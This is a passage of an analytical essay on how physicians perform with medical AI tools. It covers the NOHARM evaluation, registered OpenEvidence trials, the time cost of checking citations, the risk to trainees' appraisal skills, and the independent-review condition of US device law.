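ARISE, the research network whose test found fewer severe errors in medical products than in general-purpose models, also tested doctors on 100 of the same cases. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; expanded 2026) reports both tests. The cases came from electronic consultations at Stanford, with details altered to protect the patients.

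Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each possible action in a case from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower counts as a harm of commission, and omitting one rated 7 or higher counts as a harm of omission. The final score combines precision and recall, and a severe error weighs 24 times as much as a mild one. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than that of any AI system the team evaluated.

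In April 2026, 101 board-certified generalist physicians in the United States each wrote plans for six of these cases, two under each of three conditions:

- conventional resources, such as internet search and reference works, with no AI tools
- a chat window with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model
- any resource they liked, including AI chatbots and medical answer engines

The order of the conditions varied among physicians so that practice would not favour any one condition. Physicians scored modestly higher with GPT-5.4 or a free choice of tools than with conventional resources, but still below the leading models working alone.

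Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent GPT-5.4 a message, and those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case. Sending more messages was not associated with a higher score. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. Rejecting good advice was therefore a common problem in this study, while the Lahore trial was designed to reveal the opposite problem, accepting bad advice.

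I would not conclude that doctors should accept everything on the model's list. The raters judged only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost, so they had little reason to mark down a long list of tests and referrals. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, physicians in a real clinic spread tests over several visits and limit those unlikely to help, whereas a model can list them all without penalty. The NOHARM grading software also often counted an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it. Some of the omissions were probably sensible choices or matters of wording. But the cases came from generalists who wanted a specialist's help, so some of the missing actions were probably important.

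In July, OpenEvidence announced that physicians had used its product more than ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and all other external AI chatbots combined. In the third condition, physicians chose which tools to use, and their choices ranged from reference works to commercial AI products. The paper charts these choices but gives no counts in its text. Physicians could name several resources for one answer. The researchers recruited them through social media and the mailing lists of academic medical centres, so their choices may not match those of doctors in general.

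Popularity is also weak evidence of quality. In a later, unplanned analysis, only some of the chosen tools were associated with higher scores. Even those differences could arise because better-informed physicians prefer certain tools. Wu and colleagues give the same warning about their comparison of physicians who did and did not use AI.

Other randomized trials also suggest that a doctor working with a model doesn't necessarily outperform the model alone. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they weren't clearly better than the AI alone in either case.

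### Trials of OpenEvidence

Two small registered studies examine OpenEvidence itself. PRECISE, at Montefiore Medical Center in New York, randomly assigns internal medicine residents and senior physicians to OpenEvidence or ChatGPT. In one 90-minute video session, they solve cases based on real patients, and blinded scorers grade their answers with a validated rubric (TrialX). The study's official title names a different product, ClinicalKey AI, but according to the registry entry, it uses OpenEvidence. The study has no group without AI, so it can show which tool helps more but not whether either is better than an ordinary search.

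The trial's registry entry lists a target of 27 participants, according to Syfrah, a site that republishes trial records. With 13 or 14 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Two tools in common use rarely differ by that much, so a null result would be weak evidence that they are equally good.

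iatroX's *OpenEvidence’s PRECISE Trial*, a blog post by a company with a competing product, describes the comparison as one with GPT-4, which is now an old model. The main outcome is the quality of the physicians' reasoning, and the trial also records their speed and confidence. The results were not out when iatroX wrote about it.

The second study, registered as NCT07199231, follows 20 residents at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts as they care for real patients. Each resident, after some training in writing prompts, follows the same steps:

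1. State the clinical question.
2. Ask OpenEvidence and write down a conclusion.
3. Look the question up in a standard reference such as PubMed or UpToDate.
4. Write down a final conclusion, and record whether the reference changed it and whether OpenEvidence's answer raised any safety concern.

Experts then rate, on a ten-point scale, how appropriate the conclusions based on OpenEvidence were. The researchers will also compare its answers with those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The study has no control group, but it measures how often checking a source changes a doctor's mind, which the larger studies did not. It may underestimate this, because a resident who has already written down an answer may read the reference looking for agreement. The study was still enrolling when its record was last updated in February 2026, and the researchers expected to finish in September.

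### Time saved and time spent checking

A tool that finds papers quickly saves time only if checking them doesn't use up the time it saved. The trade-off for one question is:

time saved = time to search by hand − (time to read the answer + papers checked × time to check one paper)

The time a deep research agent spends searching doesn't count toward the doctor's time, since the doctor can see another patient meanwhile. Suppose the Cleveland oncologist would need 90 minutes to do the search and reading herself. The agent's report takes her 10 minutes to read, and each paper takes 8 minutes to open and compare with the sentence that cites it.

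- checking 3 papers: 90 − (10 + 24) = 56 minutes saved
- checking 10 papers: 90 − (10 + 80) = no time saved
- checking all 40 papers: 90 − (10 + 320) = 240 minutes lost

The saving therefore depends on leaving most of the report unchecked. If 6 of its 40 references led to the wrong paper, close to the 16% in Jeong's audit, checking three at random would have a 39% chance of finding at least one of them. Finding no error in three papers is weak evidence that the rest are sound, so it is sensible to choose the three by their effect on treatment, as Wong and colleagues advise.

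Experiments have not consistently found that AI saves doctors time. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. The trial tested treatment decisions, not literature searches, and some of the extra time may have gone into better thinking. In trial matching, AI greatly reduced decision time, but that measure excluded the time spent reading patients' notes. In the randomized comparison, AI did not significantly speed up whole-chart reviews.

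iatroX calls the time spent checking citations a hidden cost of tools that retrieve documents. PRECISE will record the total time per session, but a total can mislead. A group that finishes early may have a better tool or may have skipped the checking, and only a record of which sources the doctors opened could tell these apart.

### Whether trainees lose the ability to appraise evidence

Wong and colleagues warn that relying on AI summaries could erode clinicians' critical appraisal, the skill of judging how far to believe a study. Residents learn this by reading methods sections and noticing, for example, that a reported response lasted six weeks on a reduced dose. Someone who reads only the summary can miss such details. Wong and colleagues add that subtle citation errors are hard to detect without an expert's cross-checking, so a doctor who loses the skill is also less able to catch the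 tool's mistakes.

The experiments on faulty advice support part of this argument. If expertise protected the physicians in the Columbia DBMI article, trainees who never acquire it would be more vulnerable to faulty advice, as the laypeople were. The Lahore result also suggests that a course on AI doesn't fully replace that protection. These experiments don't show that anyone has lost a skill, because each measured doctors using a tool at one moment, not how well they worked without it years later.

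Trainees describe habits that should preserve the skill. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of general practice trainees in Germany, found that they typically worked out their own diagnosis first and then used a model to challenge it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The junior specialists reviewed the diagnostic agent's suggestions in a similar order, and accuracy rose overall. But people who volunteer to discuss how they reason may be more careful than their colleagues, and they may still be persuaded without noticing, as the doctors who followed faulty advice in the experiments presumably were.

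The danger may be smaller than Wong and colleagues fear, because doctors have long relied on summaries in textbooks, guidelines and UpToDate, and most don't appraise every trial they act on. An answer that links each claim to a paper might even lead a curious resident to read more originals than a textbook would. But editors and committees check those older summaries before publication, while nobody has checked an answer that software wrote seconds ago. Trainees therefore need to be able to appraise trials more with the new tools than with the old ones. The before-and-after test of residents that Bihorac has proposed would show whether they are keeping that skill.

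### The independent-review test in US law

US law also depends on doctors being able to check what software recommends. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device, which leaves it outside the FDA's device rules. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not process medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record, published studies or guidelines.
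- It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that its maker does not intend her to rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies these conditions, but the four conditions in the statute remain. Software that fails one of them may count as a device. That doesn't make it illegal, but the FDA can then require evidence of safety before it is sold.

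The fourth condition applies to the software and its intended use, not to what the doctor does. An answer engine can make its basis reviewable by linking each claim to a paper, even if most doctors never open the link. The condition is harder to apply to a deep research agent. The oncologist can read the abstracts it cites, but not always the full papers, and she can't inspect the ranking. A trial matcher that lists the reasons for and against each trial is easier to review, because she can compare those reasons with the protocol and the patient's record. The exclusion doesn't cover a matcher that gives recommendations to patients, since the third condition requires that they go to a health professional.

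The faulty-advice trial shows the weakness of this safeguard. The physicians in Lahore who received faulty advice did worse than the others, even though they had the whole written case, could see that it contained no electrical muscle test, and had recently studied how to evaluate AI answers.

Malpractice law may also discourage doctors from rejecting AI advice after they review it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that physicians who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Doctors who know this have a reason to follow recommendations they doubt. The temptation may be strongest outside their specialty, where they would find it hardest to defend their doubts in court.
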